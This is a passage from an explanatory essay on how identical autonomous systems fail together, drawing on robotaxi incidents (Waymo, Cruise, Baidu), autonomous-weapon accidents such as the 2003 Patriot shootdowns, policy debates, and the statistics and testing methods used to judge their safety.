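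Another of the four designs gives the channels different jobs. One drives, a second checks whether the planned path is safe, and a third always has a plan for stopping the car. An unsafe plan from the first channel causes harm only if the second wrongly approves it. Several programs no longer have to solve the same hard problem, but the model still allows for common causes that disable the driving and checking channels together. Two learned systems trained on similar scenes might overlook the same obstacle.

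In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) paired Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, with a simpler checker that groups lidar measurements into obstacles and does not learn from examples. The checker does not need to identify an object, so it avoids the confusion over labels that contributed to the Tempe crash. In a simulator, it protected the car when the main system failed to detect an obstacle, as long as conditions stayed within stated limits. It cannot drive the car to its destination, and it guards only against the faults its designers chose to cover.

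## What have driverless car fleets shown?

Driverless taxis have failed in all three ways on public roads. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, runs much the same driving software in more than 3,000 cars. By most published measures, these cars crash less often than human drivers, but they have also repeated one another's mistakes, and on some evenings many have stopped in traffic at once.

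### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged which way the pickup was heading and hit it. Minutes later, in a different place, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to The Drive (2024). Both collisions were minor.

Waymo began sending out a correction nine days later and announced a recall the following February (Waymo, 2024). For a driverless fleet, a recall is usually a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage. Shepardson (2024) reported in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* that all 444 cars already had the new software by the time Waymo announced the recall.

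Any other Waymo car that approached the pickup from a similar angle was likely to make the same wrong prediction as the one that had hit it. A human driver might also have misread such an odd vehicle, but that mistake would be little guide to what the next driver would do.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

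Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems until a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the new release |
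| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it (the first known case) |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | A correction reaches all 3,067 cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and Waymo knew of no collisions. NHTSA (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a single car driving the fleet's average distance would receive one about every 35 years. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it judged from one incident in Atlanta and the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

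Waymo's software update did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more illegal passings after the update and wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said every car was corrected. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

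Waymo's explanation may therefore have been right but incomplete. A company can copy a correction to every car in days, but the correction may fail if the company does not yet understand the problem.

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, then drove into the water. Waymo restricted operations in bad weather the same day and soon recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In its notice, NHTSA (2026) described the restrictions as an interim measure and said Waymo was still developing the full remedy. Another Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

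Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reported that the company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a solution. In November, California banned the cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo also filed another recall over closed lanes, again without a finished remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

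### The Cruise collision

Late on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

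Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after certain collisions. An engineering review commissioned by the company found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it made the car pull over. Part of the woman's legs was still visible to one camera, but the software did not recognise them. The review concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

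Moving out of traffic is sensible after a light scrape, because a stopped car can cause another crash. The designers had planned for collisions and for pedestrians, but not for a person trapped under the car after another vehicle had thrown her there. By moving after the first impact, the car added to the injuries she already had.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Cruise estimated that without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cover that distance in 5 to 50 weeks. Only one Cruise car is known to have encountered this situation, but the others had the same defect.

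Police officers can also surprise a driverless car, because they can overrule the signs and signals it relies on. California highway patrols sometimes slow all the traffic on a freeway by weaving across the lanes with their lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past one of these rolling roadblocks. Waymo also recalled its software over another incident, in which a car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from it, and a collision followed.

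### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could handle dark signals, and treated them as four-way stops. In some cases, though, a car would ask a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and would wait for an answer. In its reply to questions from California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

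- Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and tried to park its cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of the stops involved dark signals and that some would have happened in ordinary traffic.

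The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes, and a third blocked firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before Waymo says the trouble began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

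These records are incomplete because city staff were busy with the emergency, and the agency admits that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. But delays to an ambulance are serious even if the total is uncertain.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure". This is a fair description of the overload, though the rule that triggered the cars' requests was part of their design. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it adopted the rule as a precaution early in its deployment and was revising it to suit a larger fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule worked well for one car at a time. Its weakness was that every car had it, so the power cut triggered requests from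 hundreds of them on the same evening.

### Why enough staff can suddenly be too few

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo has 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which can be enough if the cars need help at different times but may not be if many need it at once.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, so 20 requests arrive per minute, half of what the workers can handle. If the requests are independent, fewer than one request in 200 has to wait. More than 40 would arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the workers would soon clear the excess.

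Now suppose the traffic lights fail across the city and the cars need help more often. A car that is waiting does not send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. Let N be the number of cars, T the minutes that each drives between requests, μ the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and W the number of cars held up. The cars still driving send (N − W) ÷ T requests a minute. The queue settles when this equals μ, which gives:

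W = N − μT

A newly stopped car then waits for W ÷ μ minutes.

| Each car asks once every | Cars held up | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | About 10, all being helped | Almost none |
| 15 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

There is little disruption until each car requests help more than once every 20 minutes. Beyond that, a modest increase in requests leaves a quarter or half of the fleet stopped in the road. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet does not help, since 8,000 cars with 200 workers would wait just as long as a smaller fleet with the same ratio of cars to workers.

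Real conditions are probably worse than this. If confused traffic makes each request take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the staff can answer only 20 a minute. With requests every 10 minutes, 600 cars would then be stuck, and the wait would triple to 30 minutes. The example also assumes that staff can free the cars in any order. Stanford CIS noted in an analysis of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car as a separate case is poorly suited to that. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and adding staff does not help cars that have lost their connection.

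Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars had stopped taking new passengers but were still on the streets, and those returning to a depot still had to cross intersections where the traffic signals were out.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also notify the whole fleet of a power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example, if this removed three requests in four, each car would send one every 40 minutes instead of every 10, and the queue would disappear without new staff. But the human check existed because a car might misjudge a dark intersection, and if a message telling cars to be more decisive is wrong,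 it will affect the whole fleet.

### Stoppages elsewhere

On 31 March 2026 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 500 cars, so perhaps a fifth of them stopped.

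Some passengers were stuck for hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the backs of stopped cars. China suspended new permits for driverless cars, at least the second time an incident involving Baidu had led regulators to do so, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* (AutoTechInsight) reported that some cities later resumed issuing permits.

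Police blamed a "system failure", and in late April Baidu had still not commented on the cause. EVMagz relays a report, unconfirmed by Baidu, that customer service staff blamed the network. A defect in every car's software would be a copied error, while the loss of a network or central server could stop cars that had no defect. The public evidence doesn't show which it was, or why most of the fleet apparently kept going.

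San Francisco has had two more episodes. In July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, heavy rain flooded some streets, and several cars stopped and blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until the weather improved (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

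Flooding is difficult to handle because a rule that makes one car more cautious also makes the whole fleet more likely to stop together. A car in San Antonio drove into water, which was dangerous, while cars in San Francisco caused trouble by not driving into it. It is not known whether the correction for one problem caused the other.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars, however, have a good record on crashes. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) gives two recent figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found about 65% fewer crashes than with human drivers, and Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes that cause serious injury. The two figures are compatible because most crashes are minor and Waymo's figure covers only those that cause serious injury. The institute's figure deserves extra weight because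 Waymo did not produce it.

Waymo also claimed in December 2025 that its cars had a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers did, and in March 2026 that they had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco. All these comparisons depend on where, when and in what cars the humans were driving. Almost any city taxi would look safe compared with people driving on rural roads at night, or in old cars without modern brakes.

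In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers examined the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025. They took these crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar types of vehicle. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that caused injury were 96% less frequent than with human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent than with human drivers.

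A confidence interval is especially important for rare crashes, because the same percentage can be based on very different amounts of evidence. In every row of this invented table, a fleet has about 94% fewer crashes than expected.

| Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes the fleet had | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 67% to more than 99% |
| 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
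| 200 | 12 | 90% to 97% |

Even the first row would be a large improvement. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million a week they would have passed 200 million around the middle of 2026. That is enough to draw fairly firm conclusions about injuries, but deaths are rarer, so conclusions about them need far more mileage.

These figures leave out the ambulance that waited 40 minutes behind a Waymo car and the illegal passings of school buses, because nothing collided. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval also treats crashes as independent events, so the interval does not allow for a defect that causes many crashes at once.

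### Can a safer fleet still have a worse day?

The argument that identical cars carry a special risk has three premises:

1. The fleet has fewer serious crashes than human drivers on average.
2. Its cars share defects, so many could fail together.
3. Human drivers err separately, so they have no equivalent.

If all three are true, a fleet can be safer than human drivers in most years and still have a day far worse than human drivers would have.

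There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, at least in the cities where it operates. That evidence does not automatically apply to other companies. Cruise also said its cars crashed less often than human drivers, and that may have been true on the day of the collision in San Francisco.

The evidence for the second premise is strong for stoppages but much weaker for crashes. No single defect is known to have caused many injuries across a driverless fleet in a short time. The school bus defect reached over 3,000 cars, but they met buses one at a time and could still detect and avoid people. Testing and gradual release should also catch defects that are both severe and easy to trigger, since the first few cars to receive one would soon crash. The defects that get through tend to need rare conditions, so the remaining risk is a rare condition that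 affects many cars at once, as the power cut did. The cars stopped during the power cut, which was much better than driving on blindly.

Some invented numbers show how much such a day would matter. Suppose human drivers covering the same distance as the fleet would seriously injure 100 people a year, while the fleet injures 10 in ordinary driving. Suppose also that a shared defect injures 300 people in a single day once every 30 years, on average. That adds 10 injuries a year, so the fleet's long-run average is 20 a year, a fifth of the human figure. Such a day would have to happen about once every three years to cancel the benefit.

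The average therefore survives the objection, but the measured record does not tell us the true average. The chance that no such day occurs in the first three years is:

e^(−3/30) ≈ 90%

A careful study of those years would most likely find 10 injuries a year and miss half of the risk. One day with 300 serious injuries might also be worse for a city than 300 spread over many years, since its hospitals could not treat them all at once. Neither point shows that people would be safer driving themselves.

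### How separate are human errors?

Human drivers do fail together. Ice makes thousands of them misjudge their braking on the same morning, fog hides the same line of traffic from every driver approaching it, and holidays bring more traffic and more drunk drivers. One crash can also cause the next. In February 2021 more than 130 vehicles collided on an icy road in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. So the third premise is false as it stands, and the argument depends on how strongly human errors are linked.

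Suppose 10,000 people drive every day, and on an ordinary day one of them crashes. On ten icy days a year the risk is 20 times as high. The average over the year is then about 1.5 crashes a day. The standard deviation depends on how the crashes are linked:

| How the crashes are linked | Standard deviation, crashes per day |
|---|---|
| Each driver has the same risk every day and errs separately | 1.2 |
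| Ten icy days a year, with 20 times the usual risk | 3.3 |
| All 10,000 crash together or none do | 123 |

Ice nearly triples the variation, and pile-ups, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the middle figure somewhat. But human drivers remain much closer to the first row than to the last. Even on an icy day, 9,980 of the 10,000 avoid a crash, because they differ in skill, speed, tyres and luck. Identical cars that cannot handle ice would lack most of those differences. They might still reach the ice at different speeds and angles, so no real fleet is likely to match the extreme in the last row.

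The triggers differ too. Ice and fog affect one region and drivers can usually see them, whereas a faulty update can reach every city where a company operates, and passengers would have no warning. Human drivers have no equivalent of the August 2025 release, which within about a month changed how thousands of cars behaved around school buses.

A fleet's owner can take every car out of service when conditions become dangerous, as Waymo did during the November floods, whereas no one could have ordered every human driver off the icy road in Fort Worth. But cars taken out of service still need somewhere to go and a way to get there. During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge in requests, and dispatchers were still calling its hotline two hours later.

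## Why are identical autonomous weapons a particular worry?

A driverless taxi harms people only when something goes wrong. A weapon does harm by design, so a mistake about its target can be enough to kill. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as A News (2026) explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*

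### Scharre's argument

Scharre, whose measures of damage potential came up at the start, devised them for an argument about such weapons:

1. A weapon that selects its own targets can go on attacking the wrong ones until a person corrects it or it runs out of ammunition.
2. A flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every other weapon of its type.
3. A military therefore has to weigh the harm that all such weapons in use at one time could do.
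4. People make deadly mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

He concludes that a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each weapon fails less often than a person would. The weapons might kill many civilians, attack their own side or escalate a crisis.

To isolate the effect of human approval, he compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting program. HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. Harpy circles over a wide area and dives into a radar when it finds one. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base.

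| Weapon | Does a person choose or approve each target? | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | Yes | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy | No | Over 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Drone with approval | Yes | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | 1, if the controller then stops it |
| Drone without approval | No | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One for each missile |

Suppose a military has 50 weapons of one type in the air, and a shared flaw makes them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. Drones that carry six missiles each and attack without human approval could make 300 wrong attacks. Harpies, each of which can attack only once, could make 50. Drones that need a controller's approval for each attack would also make 50 if every controller let one wrong attack through, but fewer if the first controller to notice warned the others. These are upper limits, because some weapons might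 not find a wrong target within reach.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The causes differed from the clock error at Dhahran in 1991.

On 24 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. A separate system, which lets friendly aircraft identify themselves, should have prevented the error but failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, but its operator accepted the computer's classification, and the Tornado's crew were killed.

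The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for it, but the battery was in an automatic firing mode and fired immediately. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

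The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, but only about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 batteries could have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft. At that scale, even a weapon that seems safe in tests can kill many people on its own side. If it wrongly fires in one of every 10,000 encounters, two million encounters would lead to 200 shootdowns.

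These events support the second step of Scharre's argument fairly well. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the weakness was not limited to one battery. The day after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot's radar because it had locked onto his aircraft, though it is unclear whether the same fault was responsible.

The first step has less support, because no battery shot down one friendly aircraft after another. Scharre credits this to the operators, who quickly regained control, and argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more. That is plausible for the Tornado, because the misclassification could easily have happened again. But he acknowledges that the cause of the second shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have recurred.

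Scharre also says that humans were "in the loop" both times. This overstates the operator's control in the second case because, by Scharre's own account, the operator either did not know or had forgotten that switching to "ready" amounted to an order to fire.

### The F-22s at the date line

In February 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific had computer failures as they crossed the international date line. Scharre writes that all onboard computer systems on eight aircraft shut down and that the aircraft were nearly lost. His source is a remark by a retired general on CNN. Accounts differ on how many aircraft were affected and how much stopped working, and there is little public evidence.

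If this account is broadly right, this was a cloned error with an unusually simple trigger. The aircraft had the same software and crossed the date line together, so none failed early enough to warn the rest. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to crossing it.

The F-22 incident is evidence that military machines can fail together, but not that they would go on attacking. The F-22 has a pilot, and a computer that shuts down does not select a wrong target. An autonomous weapon would be more dangerous if a flaw affected only its choice of targets and it otherwise worked normally, as when the Patriot classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

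### Fast escalation between automated forces

Many weapons can also do unintended harm at once without sharing a flaw. If two opposing forces both use automated systems, the systems may respond to each other faster than people can intervene. This danger is sometimes called a "flash war", and UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes it among the possible causes of failure.

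Suppose each side answers every attack with an average of 1.5 attacks, and each reply takes ten seconds. Two minutes after a single mistaken attack, 12 rounds have passed:

1.5^12 ≈ 130 attacks in one round

If people had to approve each reply and took a minute each time, only two rounds would have passed, and the number would be about 2. If each attack led to only 0.8 attacks in reply, the exchange would die out by itself. These numbers are invented, and neither side could measure the real ones beforehand, because each keeps its programs secret.

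Drones that can return to base add to the danger. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack something, but a military might send an armed drone to patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If the drone can attack without approval, it could start a battle that nobody ordered.

The 2010 Flash Crash supports part of this fear, because programs with competing owners together produced a result that hardly anyone wanted. But an exchange paused trading in the E-mini, and Scharre points out that no referee can halt both sides in a war. A military can program its own weapons to pause, but it may be reluctant to if the enemy might keep firing. The damage from a missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash.

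Other differences make escalation less likely than a market crash. Trading programs can send new orders almost without limit, while weapons need targets within range and eventually run out of ammunition. No flash war is publicly known to have happened, so market crashes can illustrate how one might happen but can't show how likely it is.

A false alarm in 1983 better shows what a person can contribute. On 26 September, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. The two governments had a hotline, but Soviet leaders might not have believed an American denial. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had reported an attack, or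 whether another officer would have made the same choice.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people also make terrible mistakes under pressure. Scharre agrees, but his argument requires people's mistakes to be less alike than those of machines, not less frequent. The Patriot case weakens this premise, because operators who had all learned to trust the same computer could have approved the same error. Human errors in war can share a cause, just as icy roads can cause many drivers to make mistakes. Even so, soldiers differ from one another far more than copies of a program do.

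Short missions and small magazines also limit the harm a single weapon can do. Even Harpy, which is fully autonomous, can make only one mistake. But these limits are less reassuring if a military launches hundreds of weapons at once. Physical access helps too. At least 30 countries have missile and rocket defences that can fire without approval while a person supervises. People on the same ship or base can disable these systems by hand, which would not be possible with a distant drone.

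The objection that a human approver may add little is harder to answer. UNIDIR argues that combining people with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm. It cites aerospace research showing that automation can increase an operator's workload and make the machine's actions harder to understand.

Even a poor approver can limit a long series of mistakes, though. Suppose a weapon with 20 missiles keeps selecting wrong targets. Its operator recognises each one as wrong only 30% of the time, but stops the weapon on doing so. The average number of wrong attacks before that is:

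(1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3

There could be 20 mistaken attacks without an operator approving targets, and about 8 with an operator who recognises only 10% of wrong targets. This assumes that the operator has an independent chance of noticing each mistake. If the operator has only the same misleading display to rely on, they may approve all 20.

Human approval is most useful when the person can see something the targeting system has missed. In April 1999 a US aircrew fired a remotely guided weapon at coordinates where they expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clear and showed what looked like a church steeple. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field.

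### US policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must still follow the law of war and each weapon's safety rules (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

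In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, so the wording may have changed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that keep performing outside their intended conditions and that people can monitor and correct. These requirements address unexpected inputs and loss of control, but the memorandum does not mention the risk of many copies failing together. It also tells agencies to obtain AI models from several companies, which could reduce shared defects, although the stated concern is dependence on a single supplier.

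Military planners are also preparing for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. According to the new text, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the possible future covered by the doctrine.

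Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo in December set deadlines for planning it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company, in February and March 2026. Anthropic had refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

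The definition of an autonomous weapon may also be too narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for shared failures because one defective targeting program could recommend wrong targets to many operators, even if every weapon needed an operator's approval to attack.

### International talks

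Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of using that rule to block progress.

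In October 2026, 163 states supported a call at the UN General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The next month, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop one and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the final text replaced "negotiate" with "develop".

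The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would address part of Scharre's concern. But a weapon can behave predictably in every test and still share a rare defect with hundreds of copies, and the ban might not apply to it until the defect had caused harm.

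## Which safeguards work against each kind of failure, and what do they cost?

A rare defect can survive every test because tests cover only a small part of what a system will encounter in use. No maker can test enough before release to rule out failures that kill people. Companies therefore also need safeguards that limit the harm when a defect gets through, and most of these take time, cost money or interrupt service.

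### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Suppose a maker wants to show that its cars have a fatal failure less than once in 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate on US roads. Let p be the chance of such a failure in one mile and n the number of test miles. If each mile carries the same independent risk, then:

P(no failure in n miles) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim 95% confidence, the maker has to drive so far that a car failing exactly once in 100 million miles would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

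e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One failure along the way raises the 300 million miles to about 474 million, and two raise it to about 630 million.

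A record with no deaths shows only that a fleet's death rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther because it would have fewer deaths to count. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would show that a fleet injures people less often than human drivers do.

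Fleets have grown since 2016. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 300 million miles in about three years. But the calculation assumes that p stays the same, and the company changes its software during that time. If a company released a new version every month, each version would drive fewer than 9 million miles at that pace. Driving that far without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once every 3 million miles.

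Some of the miles driven before an update should still count, since most of a program usually stays the same, but counting them all is too generous because an update can introduce new problems. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a new release. A maker that wants to count old miles has to show which behaviour the update could affect. This is especially hard for a learned system, because retraining can change millions of its parameters at once.

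### Simulation, deliberate faults and proofs

A driving simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and rerun every scene after each software update. Its results are useful only if the simulated sensors, roads and people behave enough like real ones. Someone also has to think of each scene, so even a billion simulated miles provide no evidence of how a car handles a sofa in the road if none of the scenes included one.

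Searching for trouble is more efficient than waiting for it to appear at random. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, score each set of outside conditions by how bad the result is and how likely the conditions are:

score = severity + ln(probability)

For example, a common gust of wind that breaks up a group of drones, with a severity of 8 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, scores 8 − 6.9 = 1.1. A freak storm with a severity of 10 and a probability of 1 in a million scores 10 − 13.8 = −3.8, so the search concentrates on the gust. The method looks for many high-scoring failures, adjusts the design to withstand them and searches again.

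Dawson and Fan tried this on simulated drones, power networks and robots. They found a more varied and representative set of failures than earlier searches that looked for a single worst case. The fastest version requires a simulator that can be used to calculate how a small change in conditions alters the result. Engineers also need to know how likely the conditions are, which is a serious limitation here because nobody can give a probability to an event they have not thought of.

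In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose, for instance by delaying messages or cutting a server's processing power, to see whether the system recovers. Huang and colleagues used it to find the narrow boundary between recovery and collapse in their database. It is useful for testing precautions a system rarely uses, such as the backoff missing from Google's Service Control. But engineers still have to choose the right faults, and a test on a live service can cause an outage, as one did at Twitter.

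A formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program, or a simplified model of it, has some property for every possible input. Bernardi and colleagues cite errors that engineers found this way, including one in the sorting routines of Python and Java. Another, in Amazon's DynamoDB, had passed design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method appears to take a lot of time and skill.

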